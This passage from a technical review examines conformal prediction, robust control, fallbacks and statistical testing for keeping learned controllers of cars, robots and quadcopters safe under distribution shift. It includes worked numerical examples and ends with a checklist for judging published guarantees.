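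As in their method, the average miss rate after T steps differs from α by (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(ηT). The numerator cannot become large. When α_k is zero or less, the interval is unbounded and cannot miss, and when α_k is 1 or more, the interval is empty and always misses. So α_k stays between −η and 1 + η, and

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT).

With a step size of 0.05, a target of 10% and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 19/T, which allows a deviation of 19 percentage points over 100 steps and 1.9 over 1,000. The bound covers deviations in both directions, and it is this large mainly because it allows for too few misses. A miss lowers α_k by 0.045 and can happen only while α_k is above zero, so α_k never falls below −0.045. The miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.045)/(0.05T), which is 2.9 percentage points over 100 steps and 0.29 over 1,000.

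The bound on the average miss rate holds for any sequence of errors, whatever causes them to change, but the misses can still be clustered. Each step without a miss raises α_k by 0.005, so after 100 such steps it has reached 0.6, and the interval has a nominal coverage of only 40%. The next 14 intervals can then all miss before α_k falls below zero. The average miss rate over the 114 steps is 12.3%, which is within the bound. A car that plans ten times a second could therefore go ten seconds without a miss and then have 1.4 seconds of wrong intervals, possibly as it reaches a crossing.

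A smaller step size narrows the interval less during periods without misses, but also widens it more slowly once misses begin. With η = 0.005, 100 steps without a miss raise α_k only to 0.15, but up to 34 misses in a row can follow.

The unbounded interval is a problem for a controller because no action is acceptable for every conceivable outcome. Shi and Jones replaced it with a known worst-case bound on the disturbance. Without a known worst case, the planner has to do something else exactly when its predictions have been failing, and the bound on the average no longer applies.

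*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the update rule with intervals that vary with the state and can be asymmetric. Zhou and colleagues train separate estimates of the interval's lower and upper ends, then score each prediction by how far the true value lies outside them. If the estimates are −0.02 and 0.05 and the true value is 0.07, the score is 0.02. The conformal step then moves both ends outward by a quantile of these scores, and an MPC planner uses the lower end in its barrier-function constraint. Zhou and colleagues describe this constraint as holding with probability 1 − α, but the update rule by itself supports only a claim about the average.

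### Enlarging the set for a shift of known size

Robust conformal prediction remains valid under any shift up to a chosen size. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh et al., 2026) describes a version that allows every error to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the errors to change arbitrarily. The method raises the quantile level to allow for ρ, then adds ε to the resulting quantile.

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 calibration errors and wants 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 901st smallest error. With ρ = 3% and ε = 0.02, the robust version uses the 932nd smallest and adds 0.02. For the cart's original normal errors, this widens the interval from about ±0.082 to ±0.111. Once ρ is close enough to the permitted miss rate of 10%, no finite interval is wide enough.

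The guarantee covers each prediction and not just the average, but only if ε and ρ are large enough to account for the shift. Calibration data from before the shift contain no information about its size. Rahaman and colleagues say the size can't be known without prior knowledge, and suggest either treating it as a tuning parameter or estimating it from some data collected under the new conditions.

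### Generating calibration data for the observed conditions

A large allowance for shift makes the planner cautious, so Rahaman and colleagues first try to reduce the shift. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates how other road users currently behave. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples by gradually removing noise, to learn how prediction errors depend on this quantity. After deployment, the planner measures the quantity, uses the model to generate calibration errors for that value, and enlarges the conformal sets to cover the remaining difference between generated and real errors.

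The test used ORCA, a simulator in which moving agents steer to avoid each other. A car had to travel along a two-lane corridor with one vehicle coming towards it in its own lane and another moving the same way in the other lane. Ten test environments differed from the original calibration data in the vehicles' speeds and, increasingly, in how far they moved sideways. The diffusion model trained on only five of these environments. The measured quantity was the other vehicles' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

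With a target coverage of 90%, Rahaman and colleagues compared four ways to set the prediction sets:

- The original calibration data led to frequent safety violations when the car followed a plan made at the start.
- Generated calibration data without an allowance for the remaining difference still led to some violations.
- Generated data with an allowance estimated from test data gave the target coverage and nearly perfect safety in all ten environments.
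- Generated data with an allowance from a theoretical formula did equally well.

The car had fewer collisions when it replanned at every step, even where coverage was poor. A low collision rate in a test with this kind of feedback therefore doesn't show that the sets have their stated coverage.

The experiment is good evidence that generated data need an allowance for error, but its conditions favoured the generator. Four of the five new environments lay between environments in the training data, and the experiment was designed so that sideways speed captured the main difference between environments. If drivers start behaving differently for a reason that the measured quantity doesn't reflect, the generated errors will be wrong.

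The theoretical allowance also has a gap, because the formula limits the root-mean-square distance between real and generated errors, while the enlargement in the test is designed for a limit on the largest distance. If 1% of errors move by 1 metre and the rest stay the same, the largest distance is 1 metre but the root-mean-square distance is only 0.1 metres. The guarantee for this version would need a further argument.

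The method also adds computing time. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total with 500 to 1,000 generated samples stayed under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car's time step was an eighth of a second, so a real car would need faster hardware or less frequent updates.

The method also assumes that the other vehicles' behaviour doesn't depend on the car's plan. Rahaman and colleagues leave that case to future work.

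### Limiting the effect of each policy update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2025 method addresses the case of the car and the pedestrian with adversarially robust conformal prediction. This technique adds to the calibrated radius the largest increase in error that a permitted change (here, an update to the car's plan) could cause.

The car starts with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and repeats the following steps:

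1. It follows the current plan many times, and the recorded pedestrians give a conformal radius q for that plan.
2. A constant β limits the pedestrian's reaction. If no action in the plan changes by more than d, no position on the pedestrian's path changes by more than βd.
3. The next plan therefore needs a radius of at least q + βd.

The size of d depends on the next plan, which depends on the radius still to be chosen. To resolve this, the method assumes that the plan changes by at most a constant L times the change in radius. With κ = βL, the new radius r′ must satisfy

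r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is at most r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the first radius r is 2 metres, the recorded pedestrians support a radius q of 0.5 metres, and κ is 0.5. The new radius is (0.5 + 1)/1.5 = 1 metre. Because the radius shrinks by 1 metre, the pedestrian may stray by another 0.5 metres beyond the recorded 0.5, and the new radius covers both. Using the recorded 0.5 metres as the radius would leave no room for the pedestrian's reaction to the change. If q is larger than r, the radius grows to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

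The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data, that the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner finds a solution. The confidence requirement makes the radius larger. For 95% confidence in 90% coverage, the method needs at least 150 runs, and with 1,000 deviations it uses the 939th smallest instead of the 901st. The confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the union bound gives no assurance for the whole series unless δ is smaller.

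In the first simulation, the pedestrian walked at a steady speed but moved away from the car as it approached, a reaction deliberately left out of the prediction model. The car had to stay at least 0.8 units away. Each episode had 1,000 calibration runs. The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 and the plan scored better on its objective, while coverage and safety stayed at or above the 90% target.

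Two rules that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to near zero. A third rule recalibrated after every episode but didn't account for the pedestrian's reaction. Its coverage was near zero in the early episodes and recovered when the radius settled, because the plan then stopped changing. The simulated pedestrian reacted by moving away from the car, and prediction errors in that direction are harmless, so low coverage doesn't mean that the car hit most of the pedestrians.

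In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew to a goal among five other quadcopters, with 200 calibration runs per episode and κ = 0.6. Its radius started at 8 metres. The first calibration gave 1.31 metres, so the formula set the next radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1.02 metres. The total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, more than with a fixed radius of 1.31 metres.

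No collisions occurred under any of the four rules in this test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the margin. The test therefore shows a gain in performance but provides little evidence about safety.

The quadcopter test also departed from the theory in two ways. First, it used κ = 0.6, while the theorem that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. An inequality in the proof still shows that, when the radius is shrinking, its distance from the final value falls by at least a quarter per update at κ = 0.6, apart from sampling error, which fits the result. Second, and more important for safety, the method computed a radius for each of the five other quadcopters and used the largest. If each stays within that radius with a probability of 90%, the probability that all five do so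 may be as low as 50%. Measured coverage did stay above 90%.

The method's main weakness is that the engineer needs to know β before the pedestrian has reacted to the new plan. A formula gives β from Lipschitz constants of the car and the pedestrian, but the result grows quickly with the length of the plan. Over 50 steps, a sum in the formula equals 50 if differences between two walking paths don't grow, and 209 if they can grow by 5% per step.

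Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from runs with different radii. On a real road, some of those runs would use small radii that nobody has shown to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues raised the same objection to estimating Lipschitz constants for safe optimisation. A simulator avoids the danger, but its pedestrians have to react like real ones.

A finite L may not exist, because the plan can jump when a slightly smaller radius lets the car pass in front of the pedestrian instead of behind. The paper's conditions for a finite L include a convex planning problem, but keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle is not a convex constraint. A slower version of the method avoids L by solving the planning problem for several radii and checking the requirement directly, though it still needs β.

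### Barrier functions and teams of robots

The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same update rule to controllers with an inexact model. In this setting, the margin affects which states and actions occur, which in turn determine the size of the model error. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. Near the obstacles, its actual direction of motion differed from the commanded one. Each episode had 200 calibration runs, κ was 0.3, and the target coverage was 90%.

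| Rule for the margin | Runs in which the error stayed within the margin |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each episode, with no allowance for the change in policy | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate and allow for the change | 99.8% |

The third rule exceeded the target partly because its confidence requirement selects the 198th smallest of 200 errors. Again, no rule led to a collision, because an error above the margin does harm only if it occurs near an obstacle and in the wrong direction. On a second task, stabilising a pendulum, a controller with no margin failed but calibrating once worked well, so the shift caused by the policy is not always large enough to matter.

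*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore gives each mission a single score for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial robots. If one robot in five may exceed its error bound, the score is the second-largest of the five errors. The missions must still be independent of each other.

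Each class has its own margin, and changing one margin can alter the errors of the other classes, so the method needs sensitivity constants that also cover these effects. The method also replaces the earlier confidence calculation with an exact one based on the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence in 90% coverage, the exact calculation needs 29 missions to give a finite bound, while the earlier formula needs 150 runs.

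### Regulating the distance from a safe policy

The constant β describes how the surroundings react, which the engineer can only estimate or assume. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, rely on something the engineer can compute, namely the probability that each policy assigns to each action. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π that promises more reward. It deploys a compromise whose action probabilities are proportional to

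min(π(action), b·π₀(action)).

A small b reproduces the safe policy, a large b reproduces the new one, and values in between give a compromise. To choose b, the method reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy by how much more or less often the compromise would take each action than the safe policy does. It starts with a small b and increases it until the estimated risk reaches the limit. The estimate includes one imaginary case with the largest possible loss and weight, to allow for the unknown next outcome.

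Suppose a delivery robot's safe policy takes a shortcut on 10% of trips, and a new policy would take it on 80%. In 1,000 trips under the safe policy, the robot used the shortcut 100 times and failed on 10 of those trips. It never failed on the long route. A permitted risk of 5% would let the robot take the shortcut on half of its trips. Including the extra case lowers that limit to about 46%, which corresponds to b = 1.68.

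This method handles some reactions without a constant like β. If an action is a complete manoeuvre, a pedestrian's response to it is part of the recorded outcome, and reweighting accounts for how often the car will choose that manoeuvre. But the distribution of situations in which the car acts must stay the same. If pedestrians learn over several months that the cars always stop, and begin to step out more often, the old records no longer apply.

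The guarantee covers the expected loss, averaged over situations and calibration data, so it doesn't limit the risk in a particular situation. The bound also includes a term that grows with how much replacing a single calibration case could change b. The exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

In experiments, the method kept constraint violations near a 20% target while a model chose its own training data from three datasets. In a simulated biological sequence design task, over 80% of the proposed sequences became infeasible without risk control. Moderate control lowered that share and slightly improved the best designs, because the program wasted fewer trials.

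None of these experiments controlled a machine. Many robot controllers return a single action rather than a probability for each possible action, so the designer would have to add randomness before the ratio of probabilities was well defined. The safe policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

### What the engineer must know in advance

All these remedies rely on some other knowledge in place of exchangeability. The last two in the table cover only changes that the agent causes, so they can fail if traffic becomes heavier between calibration and use.

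| Remedy | Needed in advance | Changes covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Step size; a worst-case bound for when the interval becomes unbounded | Any | Average miss rate close to the target |
| Robust conformal prediction | Largest possible size of the shift | Any up to that size | Stated coverage for each prediction |
| Calibration data generated for the observed conditions | A measurable quantity that indicates the conditions; training data across its range; a bound on the generator's error | Changes that the quantity reflects | As for robust conformal prediction |
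| Limited policy updates | A safe first margin; constants for how strongly the plan and the surroundings react | Changes in the agent's policy | Stated coverage after each update, with a stated confidence |
| Conformal policy control | A safe policy; action probabilities under both policies; an upper limit on the loss | Changes in the agent's policy | Average loss close to the limit |

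## Handling infeasibility, monitoring coverage and testing the claim

When a bound fails, the planner or filter may find no certified action. The machine still has to do something at that step, so a deployed system needs a fallback. It also needs a monitor, because a bound can fail long before the controller runs out of certified actions.

### What an infeasible problem reveals

If a controller has a proof of recursive feasibility and found a plan at the last step, it should find one now. If it doesn't, some condition of the proof has failed. The disturbance may have exceeded its bound, an obstacle may have moved into the planned path, or the solver may have stopped too early.

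Suppose the tube planner is holding the cart's planned position at 0.8. If the cart is at 1.0, a disturbance of 0.15 takes it to 1.05 despite the correction, and no plan exists there. From 0.8, the same disturbance would take it only to 0.95, where the planner would still find a plan. Infeasibility is therefore evidence that the disturbance bound was too small, but we can't infer that the bound held just because the planner found a plan.

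Some filters run out of certified actions even when their bounds hold. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that a state can be inside a barrier function's safe set even though no action within the motor's limits satisfies the barrier condition. This can happen when a car is drifting quickly towards the edge of its lane and the function measures only distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes another case in model predictive shielding, which checks whether the backup controller could take over after one fixed interval. A car already on a level crossing fails this check because braking now would stop it on the rails, although it could drive on for two seconds and then brake safely.

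### Continuing the last plan or switching to a backup

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives a predictive filter a fallback for when it finds no plan of the full length N. The filter then looks for a plan of N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. If the model error has stayed within its bound, the unused part of the last certified plan, corrected for the machine's deviation from it, is always a valid shorter plan. After N steps the machine is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

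Their filter needs this fallback because its terminal set need not be invariant. In their pendulum example, the set contains angles up to 30 degrees from hanging straight down. A pendulum released at the edge can swing slightly past 30 degrees without breaking its limits, and a full-length plan may not exist then. The fallback preserves the original guarantee, which holds for all time with a stated probability. But this is only the probability that every error stays within the bound at every step.

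If an exceeded bound caused the infeasibility, the guarantee no longer applies. Following the old plan can still help, provided the controller keeps correcting deviations instead of replaying the planned actions. For the cart at 1.05, the error from the planned position is 0.25. If later disturbances stay within 0.1, the error is at most 0.225 after one step and 0.213 after two, and this maximum approaches 0.2 over time. In the worst case, the cart could stay slightly past the end of the track for several steps. With no further disturbance, it would be back at 0.925 after one step.

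With a backup controller computed in advance, the system doesn't need to solve a new problem in an emergency. The one in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) starts from the last state that passed the safety test. Under every disturbance in the uncertainty set, it keeps the machine within its limits for N steps and returns it to the safe set by the last step, so the guarantee can start again.

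Other fallbacks have no guarantee. As a last resort, UPSi uses the agent's own action, because no controller is known to work everywhere in its estimated terminal set. The shield in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) picks the action with the largest predicted safety margin, even if that margin is negative.

### Relaxing limits with a penalty

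Another option is to let the plan exceed a limit and penalise the excess, which is called slack. This makes sense for limits that a machine can physically exceed, such as a temperature range, but not for a motor's maximum torque.

In its simplest form, the filter computes the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, then picks the action closest to the agent's proposal under the loosened limits. The filter always finds an action, but Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) explain in *Predictive control barrier functions* that it may never bring the machine back to states where a plan exists without slack. Suppose a plan exceeds a limit by 0.1 three steps from now. One step later, the same plan exceeds it by 0.1 two steps ahead, so the total slack has not fallen and there is no proof of progress.

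To fix this, they tighten the limits a little more at each planned step. With 0.01 of tightening per step, the slack in this example is 0.13 when the excess is three steps ahead and 0.12 when it is two steps ahead. They also penalise the distance of the final planned state from the terminal set, using a barrier function that some permitted action can always reduce. They prove that, if the penalty is large enough, a machine starting anywhere in a larger region around the set of states that need no slack will approach that set. They demonstrate this recovery in simulations of a simple linear system and a vehicle.

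The guarantee covers only recovery and sets no deadline for it. The machine may break its limits on the way back, and the proof assumes that the model is exact from then on.

### Relaxing the least important limits first

A single penalty treats all limits as comparable, even though avoiding a pedestrian matters more than braking gently. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the collision limit fixed and relaxes comfort limits in a chosen order. For example, a car travelling at 5 m/s can stop within 6.25 metres by braking at its limit of 2 m/s². If a pedestrian turns out to be a metre closer than predicted, the car has to brake at about 2.4 m/s² instead. It can do so only if the 2 m/s² limit was set for comfort rather than by the grip of the tyres.

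For each option, such as relaxing only the limit on jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), two neural networks replace a slow optimisation. One estimates how much relaxation the plan needs, and the other predicts whether that option makes the problem feasible. Quan and colleagues prove that the car keeps to the collision limit and exceeds the comfort limits by no more than a set amount. The proof requires bounds on how far the pedestrian departs from the prediction and on the first network's error. It doesn't cover mistakes by the network that predicts feasibility. If the pedestrian departs further than the bound allows, the algorithm reports failure and exits, so the car still needs a backup controller.

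In the one simulated scenario, a pedestrian's position jumped by 1 metre after 2.5 seconds. Relaxing the jerk limit was not enough, so the controller also relaxed the acceleration limit. At about 3.6 seconds it went back to relaxing only the jerk limit, and the car stopped without a collision. Exact optimisation gave a similar result but took longer. Ordinary penalties with suitable weights could produce similar behaviour, but Quan and colleagues note that tuning weights cannot guarantee a strict priority order and gets harder as the number of limits grows.

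### Adjusting the margin from observed violations

When violations are expensive but not dangerous, a controller can learn from them how large a margin to keep. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated bioreactor that produces antibodies. The product stays within its specification only if the cells consume less than 1.67 picomoles of glucose per cell per day. A predictive filter around the existing controller enforces this limit minus a margin.

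The method runs the process with a slightly larger margin, then a slightly smaller one, and moves the margin in the direction that gave the lower cost. The cost is meant to include both violations and excessive caution. Each trial averages 48 measurements taken five minutes apart, so the two trials needed for one adjustment take eight hours of production. Starting from zero, the margin settled at 0.026 after a few adjustments. The average cost was 0.53, compared with 1.34 without the filter.

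The filter itself accounts for part of this reduction. In an earlier run, a filter with no margin reduced the cost from 1.43 to 1.06. Adding a margin of 0.1 prevented violations but raised the cost to 1.28.

After the margin settles, a monitor compares the average cost with its earlier value and restarts learning if the cost has changed by more than 10%. When Wang and colleagues made the disturbances 30% smaller, the next check detected the change. The new margin was 0.021 and the cost fell to 0.38. They did not report a test with larger disturbances, which matter more for safety. They also assume without proof that the system remains stable while the margin changes.

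### Comparing misses with the promised rate

Cost or infeasibility reveals a bad bound only after the bound has had consequences. A more direct monitor records each predicted set and the state that followed, and counts a miss whenever the state lies outside the set. One genuine miss disproves a worst-case bound, but a probabilistic bound allows some misses, so the engineer has to compare the number of misses with the number expected.

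Suppose the allowed miss rate is 5% and the monitor counts 12 misses in 100 steps, where it expected five. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least 12 misses is

Σ from k = 12 to 100 of (100 choose k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.4%.

The engineer can reasonably conclude that the true rate is above 5%. But a monitor that repeats this test on every block of 100 steps, at ten steps a second, runs 360 tests an hour and would raise about 1.5 false alarms in that time. Raising the threshold to 16 misses reduces this to about one false alarm every 75 hours.

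Correlation between steps weakens the test further. Suppose misses come in groups of four because each wet patch on the floor lasts for four steps. The 100 steps are then 25 independent blocks, each with a 5% chance of being wet. Twelve misses correspond to three wet blocks, and the probability of three or more is 13%, so they are weak evidence against the claimed coverage. It is safer to count the runs in which any error left its set and compare that count with a guarantee for whole runs.

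A miss rate slightly above the promised one does not necessarily contradict a conformal guarantee, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes for a filter calibrated once. With 99 calibration cases, a true miss rate of 7% instead of 5% is not unusual. If 7% is too high for the machine, the engineer should recalibrate with more data.

The monitor should also report coverage over time, since an average over the whole run can hide low coverage early on. *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns the model error while controlling a system, and in its experiments coverage was too low at first and improved later. The paper's practical remedy is to train the first model on enough data before the controller starts.

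A monitor can also trigger the fallback. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) counts a miss only when the model overestimates safety. Each miss lowers the permitted miss rate through the adaptive update described earlier. Once that rate falls below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded scores, no finite interval is wide enough, and the filter switches to its safe policy. With a step size of 0.05, a target of 10% and 99 scores, three misses in a row trigger the switch.

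### Watching how often the filter intervenes

A sudden increase in the frequency of interventions may mean that the agent has changed or that the machine is working closer to its limits. A low frequency is not evidence of safety, because the filter also intervenes less often when its assumed bound on disturbances is too small. At x = 0.7, for example, the cart's filter blocks moves above 0.2 if it assumes disturbances of up to 0.1, but only moves above 0.25 if it assumes disturbances of up to 0.05. The engineer should therefore compare the frequency with its value during testing and consider it alongside the miss rate and the number of steps without a plan.

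### How many clean runs a claim needs

Before deployment, an engineer can estimate the violation rate from complete runs. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Runs without a violation | Violation rate supported at 95% confidence |
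|---|---|
| 15 | Below about 18% |
| 20 | Below about 14% |
| 100 | Below about 3% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |

If one violation occurs, it takes about 4,740 runs to support the claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%. The engineer should fix the number of runs in advance and restart the count after changing the controller. Stopping as soon as the results look good, or discarding a failed run after fixing its cause, invalidates the calculation.

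The runs must also be as long as the missions the claim covers, because a 0.1% chance of a violation every ten seconds can become a 30% chance of at least one violation over an hour.

All these figures apply only to the conditions in which the runs were recorded. If an engineer randomly splits one set of dry-floor recordings into calibration and test data, the test will show whether the code computes the intervals correctly. Even with more dry runs, it can't show how the cart behaves on a wet floor.

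### Stress tests

To learn how the system behaves under other conditions, the engineer has to create those conditions. Beirami and Islam trained an agent to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter and hold its airspeed near a target at the end of each run. They compared the agent alone, the agent with a limit on how fast the throttle could change, and the agent with a shield based on conformal prediction. They calibrated the shield under normal conditions. The harder scenarios added sensor noise, delays and throttle limits, and the hardest also included an inaccurate aerodynamic model and a sudden change of target. The table gives the share of 20 runs that met the requirement.

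| Scenario | Permitted speed error | Agent alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild stress | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong stress | 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The shield clearly improved on the agent alone under strong stress. Its advantage over the simple rate limit is less certain, because a difference this large in its favour would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two were equally good. One failure in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

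Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but their method does not support that. The shield looks six steps ahead, and its intervals have a nominal coverage of only 70% for one step under normal conditions. Adding the 30% miss rate over six steps gives a union bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The results are useful as experimental evidence, but the scenarios changed several conditions and the requirement at the same time, so it is impossible to tell what caused the failures.

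It is better to vary one condition at a time, increase it until the machine breaks a limit, and only then try combinations. The cart shows what to look for:

- **Bias.** Add a constant push towards the nearest limit, which is a harder test than random noise of the same size.
- **Delay.** Apply each correction one step late. While the cart holds its position, the largest possible error then rises from 0.2 to 0.33, although every disturbance is still within 0.1.
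- **Sensor error.** Shift the measured position. If the sensor reads 0.70 when the cart is at 0.75, the filter allows a move of 0.2, and the worst disturbance takes the cart to 1.05.
- **Larger disturbances.** Multiply recorded disturbances by 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The factor at which the first violation occurs shows how much reserve the controller has.

With delayed corrections, the error reaches 0.33 only if the disturbances push at full strength and reverse direction every four steps. Random draws will almost never produce such a sequence, but an optimiser can search for one. These tests show which assumptions the machine depends on most, but they don't give a probability of failure in use, because nobody knows how often each condition will occur.

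### A checklist for published guarantees

A reader can judge a published guarantee by asking the following questions in order:

1. What does it bound? It may limit the probability of any violation, an expected cost, or only the errors of a model. A bound on model errors protects the machine only if the controller also finds an action that is acceptable for all of them.
2. Which data does the bound come from? Look for constants that the authors assumed, such as a Lipschitz constant or a worst-case disturbance, and check that they did not calibrate on their training data.
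3. What period does it cover? Convert a limit per step or per plan into one for the whole mission. Check whether the stated confidence applies once or to every update of the model.
4. Under which policy does it hold? A conformal bound calibrated with one agent may fail after retraining, or after a change to the filter or its margin.
5. Is the tested code the version in the proof? UPSi's learning tests used simplifications that remove its guarantee, and Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins for their pendulum by simulation. Count the steps on which the controller found no plan, and check which fallback it used on them and whether the proof covers it.
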